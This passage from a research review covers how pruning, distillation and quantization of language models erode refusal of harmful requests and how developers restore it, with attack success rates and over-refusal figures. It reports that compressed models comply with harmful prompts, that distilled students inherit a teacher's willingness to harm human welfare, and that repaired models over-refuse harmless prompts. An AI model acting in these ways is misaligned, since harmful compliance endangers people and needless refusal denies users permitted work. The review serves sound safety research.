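The correction does not solve a further problem, which is that very different models can have the same safety score. The original Qwen model refuses 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. One of the healed versions, which trained on no safety data, refuses 50% and 6%. Their scores are

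$$\frac{0.97+(1-0.51)}{2}=0.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.50+(1-0.06)}{2}=0.72$$

The healed model answers half of the unsafe prompts, compared with 3% for the original, and its refusal rate on these prompts is still within the range of the pruned models. Its score on this measure nevertheless indicates almost complete recovery, because it rarely refuses harmless prompts.

This version's training mix came from a planning method that does 21 short trial healing runs, estimates how fast each ability recovers, and then divides the tokens between the data pools. The method optimises for the combined scores, so nothing in it favours the original model's balance of refusals over the new one.

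The next table compares it with Qwen's other heals. The paper does not report all of these rates, so the approximate ones come from its published scores. For the heal that allocates data by damage, the safety share is estimated from the damage on the test questions.

| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Tokens from the safety pool | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
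| Original | – | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Planned heal, 1M tokens | none | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Heal by damage, 1M tokens | about 50,000 | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Uniform heal, 1M tokens | about 167,000 | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Uniform heal, 4.48M tokens | about 750,000 | about 98% | 52% | 0.73 |

Refusal of unsafe prompts returned fully only in the uniform heals, which used the most safety data, and over-refusal returned with it. The over-refusal is unsurprising, because the original model wrote the safety answers and already refused half of the harmless test prompts. Developers who want to correct it should replace or filter out the original model's needless refusals before healing, since training longer on the same answers won't help much.

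SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after a uniform heal, compared with 43% and 8% after a version of the planned heal.

### Which examples bring back which behaviour?

Dhoka and colleagues varied the mixture of healing data but did not separate the effect of domain match from that of volume. When a heal takes fewer tokens from the safety pool, it takes more from others, so either change could affect refusal. Eighteen of the trial heals come closer to separating the two, because each used a single pool, with 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 tokens. But the researchers ran each trial once, tested it on only 60 questions per ability, and used the results mainly to plan the final mixture.

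A small driving experiment separates the effect of coverage from that of the rest of the training setup more clearly. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) pruned a network that steers a simulated car, cutting it from 73,986 parameters to 6,210. The pruned network failed all five tasks they tested: following a small loop, following a larger one, avoiding pedestrians, obeying a stop sign, and handling pedestrians and a stop sign together.

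The researchers then trained it to imitate the original network's actions in recorded driving situations (rehearsal data). One version trained only on situations from the combined task. It completed every run of that task and of the stop-sign task but failed the other three. Another version trained on situations from all five tasks and passed them all. Both versions had the same teacher, loss function and training budget.

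In the first version, rehearsing the combined task did not restore ordinary driving on the larger loop, even though the task takes place on that loop, involves pedestrians, and seems to include the skills that the easier tasks need. This suggests that rehearsing a few difficult safety examples may not restore a language model's refusal of simpler requests.

The analogy is limited because the driving network is tiny and each task had only eight test runs. Refusals also seem to transfer between topics more easily than these driving skills did, judging by Zhang and colleagues' one-shot repairs of full-size chat models.

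When Irfan and colleagues quantized the fully recovered network to 8-bit integers, it again failed both stop-sign tasks because the car stopped correctly but never moved off. The unpruned network passed every task after the same quantization, so pruning may have made the network less tolerant of rounding errors. A developer who prunes, heals and then quantizes a model should test it after quantization.

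### Would a damage score notice lost refusal?

In Qwen's heal by damage, each pool's share depends on how far the corresponding ability has fallen. This rule simplifies one in *PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing examples for retraining a pruned model.

PASER groups instructions by similarity of meaning, so that each group roughly corresponds to an ability. It then gives the original and pruned models the same instruction x and reference answer y, and compares their probabilities for every next token. For a group c, the damage score is

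$$D(c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in c}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\text{pruned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<m}),\;P_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<m})\big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical and at most 1. If the total budget is B examples, each group receives its share of the total damage:

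$$n_c=\left\lfloor B\cdot\frac{D(c)}{\sum_j D(c_j)}\right\rfloor$$

Within each group, PASER prefers examples that have a large divergence and take little compute to train on. It also leaves out examples whose concepts seem to conflict with those already chosen.

Selecting the retraining examples carefully worked well for general ability. After pruning with one method, Llama 2 7B's average score on seven common-sense reasoning tests fell from 62.9% to 57.8%. Retraining on all 52,000 Alpaca examples lowered it further, to 35.6%, while retraining on the examples PASER selected raised it to 61.1%. Giving more examples to the groups with more damage explains only part of this gain. The score was still 60.3% when the researchers instead drew the same number of random examples from each group.

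The main experiments by He and colleagues measure reasoning and text prediction, so they do not show whether PASER restores refusal. The formula for its damage score suggests that PASER could underestimate the loss of refusal, because the score averages over the whole answer, while whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words. The original and pruned models both receive the earlier words of the reference answer, so once it has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", they are likely to agree on the rest.

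Take a hypothetical refusal of 50 tokens. Suppose that the divergence is 0.8 on the first two tokens, because the pruned model would rather comply, and 0.02 on the other 48. The average is

$$\frac{2\times 0.8+48\times 0.02}{50}\approx 0.05$$

If a maths answer has a moderate divergence of 0.10 on every token, maths gets about twice as much of the budget as refusal, even though the pruned model would now answer the harmful request. Scoring only the opening tokens of safety examples would correct this.

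PASER's data groups may be a bigger obstacle to recovering refusals. PASER can select refusals only if the data contains them, and its experiments used Alpaca and LaMini, two general instruction datasets. Grouping by meaning could also put a harmful chemistry request with harmless chemistry questions, and their damage scores might hide the lost refusal.

The same difficulty arises with task scores as with token probabilities. Dhoka and colleagues' rule uses raw retention, which makes the damage to safety look small. On Qwen's test scores, the rule would give the safety pool about 5% of the tokens, compared with about 12% after the chance correction.

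### Putting deleted weights back

Healing changes the weights that survive pruning. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead restores a few of the deleted weights, without any training. The method suits pruning that sets individual weights to zero, because each deleted weight keeps its position in the network.

The researchers first look for the attention heads that matter most for safety. An attention head is a part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. They switch off each head in turn and measure how much the model's internal activations change on harmful requests. They then select only the heads with the largest effect, which might be four in the whole model.

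Within those heads, they score each weight twice, once on a small set of harmful requests with refusals and once on a small set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. In most experiments, each set has 128 examples. One scoring method, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input it receives. For example, a weight of 0.05 whose input has a strength of 2 on ordinary requests and 20 on harmful ones scores 0.1 for usefulness and 1.0 for safety. A pruning method that uses only ordinary requests might delete it.

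If S(q) is the top q% of weights for safety and U(p) is the top p% for usefulness, pruning keeps U(p), and the method restores

$$\big(S(q)\cap U(p_{\max})\big)\setminus U(p)$$

where p_max is larger than p. In one test with half of the weights pruned, p was 50, p_max was 70 and q was 35. The method therefore restored weights that ranked between the top 50% and the top 70% for usefulness and in the top 35% for safety.

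The next table shows results after Wanda pruning removed half of the weights. The first six models accept images as well as text, and their attack success rate (ASR) is the average of two tests. The last two are text-only models tested on 100 AdvBench prompts.

| Model | ASR: original | ASR: pruned | ASR: restored | Share of lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
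| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 23% | 19% | 21% |

The repair left almost all of the pruning in place, restoring fewer than two in every 10,000 of the removed weights, but in most models it recovered only 15–37% of the lost safety. The only model to recover fully had lost just three percentage points. The text-only models gave two and four fewer harmful answers, and the safety examples came from the same dataset as the test.

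Li and colleagues recovered less safety when they restored whole heads, even though this put back 18 to 650 times as many weights. They suggest that some weights work against refusal.

It is less clear whether a few components control refusal. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* reports a test in which researchers pruned half of a model's weights and also removed 30 components they had identified as critical for safety. The model gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when they removed random components instead. Refusal may be spread so widely that restoring a few weights recovers only part of it.

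### Avoiding the loss

Keeping the parts of a model that matter for refusal may be easier than replacing them later. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method that skips different parts of a model depending on the input. The full model stays in storage, so this saves computation rather than memory.

Before the model answers, the method runs a few selected tokens through part of it and records how active each channel is. A channel is one of the numbers that pass between the model's internal calculations. The method then compares this pattern with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If it is closer to the harmful average, the method protects the channels that are usually most active on harmful prompts. The paper's formula reverses this comparison, but its description is clear. In a layer with 1,000 channels and 30%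 pruning, the method would keep 700 channels, including the 300 protected ones.

After 30% pruning with protection, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of prompts on a test of disguised harmful requests, compared with 38% after pruning without it. Protection reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The pruned model's decisions to refuse or answer matched the unpruned model's 74% of the time with protection and 62% without. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 86% and 82%.

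This method needs safety data but no written refusals, since the stored patterns come from prompts alone. However, the researchers took both those prompts and the test prompts from one dataset, WildJailbreak. If the model failed to recognise a harmful prompt from another source, the method would provide no protection.

Pruning can even improve refusal if it removes whatever is suppressing it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing neurons that supported reasoning in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 brought back safe behaviour. The researchers then trained the full model to match the pruned copy's internal activations on harmful prompts. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that refusal can be inactive without being lost.

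### Distillation on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation on harmless data (the Dolly dataset) can weaken refusal, and that the chat template makes the loss worse. The attack success rate against Qwen2.5 3B on HarmBench rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template, but only to 17.8% when they presented the same data as plain text.

The template also affected how much the students learned. Gemma's average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template, but only to 23.6 without it. Weaker learning may explain some of the safety advantage of plain text.

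To find out whether the student's or the teacher's template mattered, the researchers gave the two models different templates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the test where each student's loss was greatest.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
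| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. Their results better support the combination of teacher and student formats, because using the chat template for the student alone did little damage. The teacher's own safety may also matter. One table describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and in a separate test, fine-tuning Gemma's teacher with the chat template raised its ASR on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the students learned from a teacher fine-tuned this way, they could have copied some of the damage.

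Llama's high attack success rate (ASR) for plain text looks unusual. With two other distillation losses, ASR for plain text was about 12.5%, almost the same as before distillation, but the chat template still raised it to about 26%.

The researchers recommend training in plain text and using the chat template only at deployment. This resembles Lyu and colleagues' advice to change the prompt between training and use, and it has a similar weakness. The damage partly moved to plain-text prompts, which the standard test does not cover. When the test prompts were also in plain text, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after plain-text distillation. On the same test, Qwen's ASR was higher after plain-text training than after chat training.

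Mixing the formats was a poor compromise for Gemma. Its ASR on SORRY-Bench was already 38.9% when half of the examples used the chat template.

Training with the chat template changed the models' internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts more than plain-text training did. The new direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.53–0.75 after chat training and 0.97–0.99 after plain-text training. Adding the original direction to the activations of the plain-text students lowered ASR on 40 harmful prompts from 15% to 5% in Llama and from 7.5% to 0% in Gemma. The researchers did not try this on the chat-trained students, which needed repair more.

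### Repairing a distilled student

A safer teacher does not guarantee a safer student. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* found this for students trained on a teacher's refusals. A less safe teacher can also pass on its behaviour through answers unrelated to safety.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3 32B to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicts with human welfare. Both copies then answered science and maths questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that both could answer correctly. Student models trained on these answers picked up some of their teacher's tendency. In new workplace scenarios, Qwen2.5 7B avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. The two groups of students showed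 no consistent difference on refusal tests, so such tests could miss this change.

Filtering the answers for harmful content would not help, because they contain none. The researchers identified the tokens where the two teachers would have continued differently, about 2% of the text, and left them out of the training loss. This reduced the gap between Qwen's students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points.

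Tang and Yen also tried to repair students of the harm-accepting teacher after distillation. Supervised training on safety data made them choose the harmful option more often, while preference optimisation made them choose it less often. Preference training was also the better repair overall in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. The harm-accepting teacher's students were still less cautious than an ordinary teacher's students after the same repair. Developers therefore have reason to test the teacher's behaviour before distillation, including on decisions that involve no harmful request.

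## Can a small safety set repair a quantized model?

Developers can repair refusal in a quantized model either by using safety prompts as calibration data when they decide how to round the model's numbers, or by training the model again after rounding. Both approaches have sharply reduced attack success rates (ASR) in published tests. Unlike healing after pruning, they work on a model that still has all its weights. But quantization does not always weaken refusal, so developers should first check what has changed.

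### How rounding flips a refusal

Quantization moves each number x to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

$$Q(x) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x-z}{s}\right)+z$$

Here s is the distance between points and z is an offset. Four bits allow only 16 points. If s is 0.1 and z is 0, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Some methods round only the weights, while others also round the activations. A single large activation can make rounding much less accurate for the others, because the points have to be spread further apart to include it. With 16 points between −7 and 8, s is 1, and an activation of 0.3 becomes 0.

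Suppose a model responding to a harmful request gives a probability of 0.52 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and 0.48 to "Sure". If it always picks the more likely token, it refuses. If rounding then swaps the two probabilities, it begins with "Sure" and continues from there. The loss on the refusal's first token rises only from 0.65 to 0.73. Averaged over 100 tokens, with the other predictions unchanged, the increase is 0.0008. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss and the usual measure of text prediction, rises by less than 0.1%.

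*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for such flips in reward models. If m is the gap between two scores before quantization, and rounding adds a random error with standard deviation σ, then

$$P(\text{flip}\mid m)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example above, the gap between the log-probabilities is 0.08, so a σ of 0.2 gives a 34% chance of a flip. If the probabilities had been 0.90 and 0.10, the gap would be eleven times σ and a flip would almost never happen. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that answers fixed-choice questions. The questions on which the original was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test, but 86–90% of the flips in two 4-bit versions.

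Random errors should flip borderline answers in both directions and leave the refusal rate about the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the 8-bit versions, a judge model changed its verdict on 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rates barely changed. The rates for two of the 4-bit versions did shift, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0%. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

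Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with random errors of the same size. Across six random versions, the average shift was close to zero in both models. Adding half of the real error to Llama lowered compliance by 5.8 points, but raised the average loss on harmless text by only 0.005. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular rounding error, and measuring loss on harmless text can miss the change.

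The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance did not mean it was better at recognising harm. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports larger changes in over-refusal at 4 bits. Refusal of safe XSTest prompts rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, although the average across all the models barely changed. Training on refusals could make over-refusal worse in the 0.5B model.

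### How much of the damage comes from rounding?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reported much larger safety losses in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Of the four quantization methods they tested, AWQ rounds the weights without training the model, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also fine-tune it. They compared three small datasets for the fine-tuning: ordinary conversations from UltraChat, examples that teach absolute obedience, and harmful questions with harmful answers.

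The table shows the ASR of Llama 2 at 4 bits. The original model's ASR was 0.3%.

| Method | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization compromises safety, especially at lower bit widths, but much of the damage probably comes from the fine-tuning. The attack success rate (ASR) of their 8-bit models was at most seven points below that of the lower-bit models, even though 8-bit quantization rounds the weights much less coarsely. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to raise the unquantized Llama's ASR to 50.0%.

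AWQ's ASR at 4 bits also has to be compared with the original model's. It reached 42.4% in a test that varied the sampling settings to provoke harmful answers, but the original model's ASR was 25.1% with the same settings. Across the six settings, AWQ raised ASR by between 4.5 and 17.3 points.

### Training the quantized model to answer like the original

Q-resafe, the repair that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the quantized model on comparisons with its own original:

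1. They give each prompt to both models and label the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected. No person has to write or rank anything.
2. They score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. This estimates how much the loss depends on the weight. They select the top 60% and repeat the selection every 1,000 updates.
3. They train two LoRA matrices, A and B, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), changing only the entries linked to the selected weights.
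4. They round the result and add it to the quantized weights.

If Q⁰ is a quantized weight matrix and M marks the selected weights with ones, the repaired matrix is

$$Q = Q^0+\mathrm{Quant}(M\odot AB)$$

The reference model in the DPO loss is the quantized model before repair.

Q-resafe gave the 4-bit Llama an ASR of 1.8% with ordinary conversations, 13.6% with the obedience examples and 13.5% with the harmful examples. With ordinary conversations, Llama scored 69.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, compared with 71.4 for the original and 63.9–67.2 for the other three methods. Gemma's ASR was 10–15% after repair, compared with 9.2% originally. Neither of the paper's usefulness tests measures over-refusal.

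The preference pairs seem to matter more than which weights are updated. On the model quantized with QLoRA, supervised training left the attack success rate (ASR) at 26.9%, while ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both reached 2.4%. Selecting weights mainly saved time. Updating 60% of the weights instead of all of them cut training from 2.1 to 1.2 GPU-hours and raised ASR from 1.6% to 1.8%, but updating only 20% raised it to 13.9%.

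This is not clear evidence that a small safety set can repair a quantized model. The best result came from harmless conversations, so the model may have recovered its refusals by learning to imitate the original model's general behaviour. The number of harmless conversations is also uncertain, because the paper describes the set as ten samples in one place and names the much larger UltraChat-200k collection in another.

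Chen and colleagues also tried a version without training, which keeps the selected weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. In the AWQ test above, it lowered ASR from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the original model's rate. However, keeping the default 60% of weights in 16 bits would bring the average to 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

### Repairing refusal while rounding

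In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization itself to repair a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. They train a linear classifier for each layer of the original chat model, using a pool of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 50 harmless ones. The harmful prompts need no written refusals.

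The method learns only the quantization settings, such as scaling factors and the limits of the grid for the weights. At each layer, it applies a different loss to each kind of prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{harmless}}=\lVert Wh-\hat W\hat h\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{harmful}}=\lambda\log\!\left(1+e^{-(a^{\top}\hat h+b)}\right)$$

W and h are the layer's weights and activations before quantization, and the versions with hats are the quantized ones. The first loss keeps the layer's output close to its original value, which preserves the skill learned in fine-tuning. In the second loss, a and b come from the classifier, which gives a higher score to activations that look more harmful. With λ set to 1, the loss is 0.69 for an activation on the classifier's boundary and 0.05 for one with a score of 3. The settings therefore move harmful requests further onto the harmful side, where the original model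 would refuse them.

Harmful prompts make up 75% of the calibration set because this gave the best balance. At 50%, the fine-tuned Llama 2 answered 15.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.7% at 75%, with no gain in accuracy. At 100%, the first loss had no harmless prompts to act on, so nothing kept the layers' outputs near their earlier values. The model produced incoherent text, which explains its very low ASR.

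The next table shows models fine-tuned on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples, before and after Q-realign with 8-bit weights and activations. Accuracy is the score on MMLU.

| Model | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

These are strong results for 200 calibration prompts, although the classifiers need another thousand. On Llama, Q-realign also did better than Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt, averaging an ASR of 7.6% compared with 12.7% over five levels of harmful contamination. Tan and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound alarming. The repair could make the model refuse some of these too, because the same quantization settings apply to every request.

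Q-realign worked less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, ASR was 13.6% and accuracy 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the output became incoherent. The 2.9% ASR there is as meaningless as the one from the all-harmful calibration set.

### Preserving safety without safety prompts

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to prevent the damage instead. They calibrate on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and use no safety data at all. The safety signal comes from comparing the chat model with the base model that developers trained it from. The loss is

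$$\mathcal L = K\big(p_{\text{chat}},\,p_{Q}\big)_{S_{\text{top}}}-\alpha\,K\big(p_{\text{base}},\,p_{Q}\big)_{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the three p's are the next-token probabilities of the chat, base and quantized models. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the chat model on the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second term, which is subtracted, rewards the quantized model for differing from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Like the weight difference that RESTA avoids, this term mixes safety with other effects of chat training.

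Wee and colleagues compared loss functions on Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice safety questions.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity (lower is better) | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 6.14 | 50.3% |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 7.23 | 62.6% |
| 4-bit, squared error | 8.37 | 57.2% |
| 4-bit, ordinary divergence | 8.28 | 58.0% |
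| 4-bit, contrastive loss | 8.41 | 60.1% |

Of the three 4-bit versions, the one made with the contrastive loss had the highest safety score and the worst perplexity. Choosing the version with the best perplexity would therefore have meant choosing a less safe model. The two measures also rank models differently before quantization, since the base model predicts Wikipedia text better than the chat model but scores lower on safety.

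The size of the benefit is less certain. The lead over the best earlier method was 2.6 points on Llama 3.1, but only 0.8 on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2 7B. Raising the number of tokens in the second term from 5 to 10 to 50 changed the safety score from 57.0% to 58.4% to 57.4%, so differences of about a point may be noise. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model refuses, but the contrastive loss did better in a separate AdvBench test of refusal on Qwen2.

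### Rounding the attention cache

Quantizing a model's attention cache can also make it lose refusals, even when its weights stay in 16 bits. The cache stores a key and a value vector for every earlier token so that the model does not have to compute them again. It takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so operators often quantize it.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized the KV caches of 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%. No bit width was safe for every model. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, while Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. With an 8-bit format available in vLLM, a common serving program, Qwen lost 30.3%.

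The researchers trace the differences to channels, the individual numbers within each key or value vector. If all channels share one grid, the channel with the widest range sets the spacing. If the channels that matter for refusal have a range of 2 and the widest has a range of 10, the shared grid is five times coarser than one fitted to the refusal channels, and their average squared error is 25 times larger. Giving each channel its own grid would remove 96% of that error. If the refusal channels are already the widest, separate grids hardly help.

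Their diagnosis measures this directly. They quantize the cache of one layer at a time and find the layer where most refusals flip, which takes at least 50 prompts. At that layer, they compare a shared grid with separate grids on as few as 20 prompts:

$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate with separate grids}}{\text{flip rate with a shared grid}}$$

A high value favours using a separate quantization grid for each group of 64 channels, while a low value favours keeping the most sensitive layers in 16 bits.

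| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost, before → after the fix | Fix | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% → 1.9% | First two layers in 16 bits | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% → 7.3% | Groups of 64 channels | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3 | 43.8% → 6.9% | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% → 2.7% | Groups of 64 channels | about 3% |

The diagnosis is useful but not enough to select a fix. Under the paper's written rules, Qwen, Mistral and Phi should all have received a combination of the two fixes. On Qwen, protecting the first four layers worked worse than protecting the first two, so a developer still has to try several settings. The headline measure also counts only lost refusals, so it misses new refusals of safe prompts. At 2 bits, Yi 1.5 9B complied with more than half of the unsafe XSTest prompts it had refused before quantization,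 while its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

### Calibration or later training?

The next table compares what each approach needs and what happens to it at low precision.

| Approach | Data | Reported cost for a 7B model | Results at low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe, training after rounding | Answer pairs written by the two models; number unclear | 1.2 GPU-hours | ASR of 1.8% with 4-bit weights, 5.9% at 3 bits, 12.4% at 2 bits |
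| Q-realign, calibration with safety prompts | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 for the classifiers | 1.4 GPU-hours | Incoherent with 4-bit weights and activations |
| Contrastive loss, calibration without safety prompts | 128 Wikipedia passages and the base model | 26 minutes on one GPU | Partial recovery with 4-bit weights and activations; lower not tested |
| Attention-cache diagnosis | 20 prompts, or at least 50 with the layer scan | About 35 GPU-minutes | Depends on the model; Gemma recovered at 2 bits |

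Calibration with safety prompts has the clearest data requirement, and nobody has to write answers. Training after quantization held up better as the weights lost precision, perhaps because it can change the weights, while calibration only adjusts how they are rounded. The two methods need similar resources. But they repair different damage, and the Q-resafe experiments round only the weights, so the table can't show which method would work better on the same model.

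Developers can also strengthen refusal before quantizing. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that 100 steps of safety training substantially lowered the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B, both before and after its weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits.

Switching to a different quantized version may be easier than any of these repairs. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. At 4 bits, the popular Q4_K_M format shifted neither Llama 3.2 3B nor Qwen2.5 3B, although the default format had shifted both. Kaya also notes that no Q4_K_M version in Kadadekar's audit changed refusal by more than three points. These results are a reason to test a few versions before training one, though they don't show that Q4_K_M is safe for every model.

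### Does the calibration data need to match the domain?

Researchers do not appear to have compared equal numbers of in-domain and general safety prompts as calibration data for quantization. Chen and colleagues' three datasets differ in how harmful they are, not in domain. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares safety data with general instructions when pruning a model, but uses only general text to calibrate AWQ.

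The closest comparison is a study of social bias. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) quantized a Mistral model with calibration data from ordinary web text and from two collections of stereotypes. The choice of data barely affected general performance, with perplexity between 7.48 and 7.69. On the same stereotype data, switching to a loss designed to reduce bias raised accuracy on one bias test from 32.0% to 43.5%. If refusal behaves similarly, adding medical safety prompts to a standard calibration set may achieve little unless the loss also treats harmful and harmless prompts differently, as Q-realign's does.

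A fair comparison of medical and general calibration prompts would need several quantized versions for each. Each calibration set produces its own rounding error, and Kaya's six random errors shifted Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. With only one version of each, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

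## How does safety data differ from task data?

When Dhoka and colleagues healed their pruned models, refusal returned quickly, while maths was still recovering after more than four times as much training. The table compares safety data and task data on four points.

| | Task data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| How fast gains level off | Quickly for calibration, slowly for maths training | After one to about 1,000 examples |
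| Whether more data can do harm | Sometimes, if the data is poor or unsuitable | Yes, by causing over-refusal when harmless examples don't keep pace |
| What counts as a correct answer | Often something a program can check | Depends on the user's intent, and the wording matters too |
| General or matched data | Depends on the skill and the test | General for broad loss of refusal, matched for narrow failures |

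### How fast do gains level off?

Much of the evidence on small amounts of task data comes from studies of calibration rather than training. Williams and Aletras (2023) ran the first broad test in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They drew ten calibration samples from each of five text sources, and each sample contained 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. They used every sample to compress nine models with two pruning and two quantization methods, producing 1,800 compressed models.

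On LLaMA 7B, three of the four methods reached a stable average task score with only a few passages. The exception was the pruning method SparseGPT, whose perplexity fell from 55.3 with one passage to 11.1 with 128. With Wanda, the other pruning method, perplexity fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. Wanda probably needs fewer passages because it measures only the strength of each input to a layer, while SparseGPT also estimates how the inputs vary together. LLaMA 7B's layers have at least 4,096 inputs, so a single passage of 2,048 tokens can't determine all of those relationships.

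Later studies also found that calibration needs little data. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) found no improvement beyond 256 samples when readjusting each weight matrix separately after pruning. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain beyond a small sample for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, each layer contains many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Pruning here removes whole experts.

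These figures give little indication of how much data a model needs to relearn a task. Dhoka and colleagues tried to predict maths recovery from their trial heals, but the trials were too short to show how slowly maths recovers. In three of the four models, healing for longer on an equal mix retained significantly more maths than the planned mixtures did.

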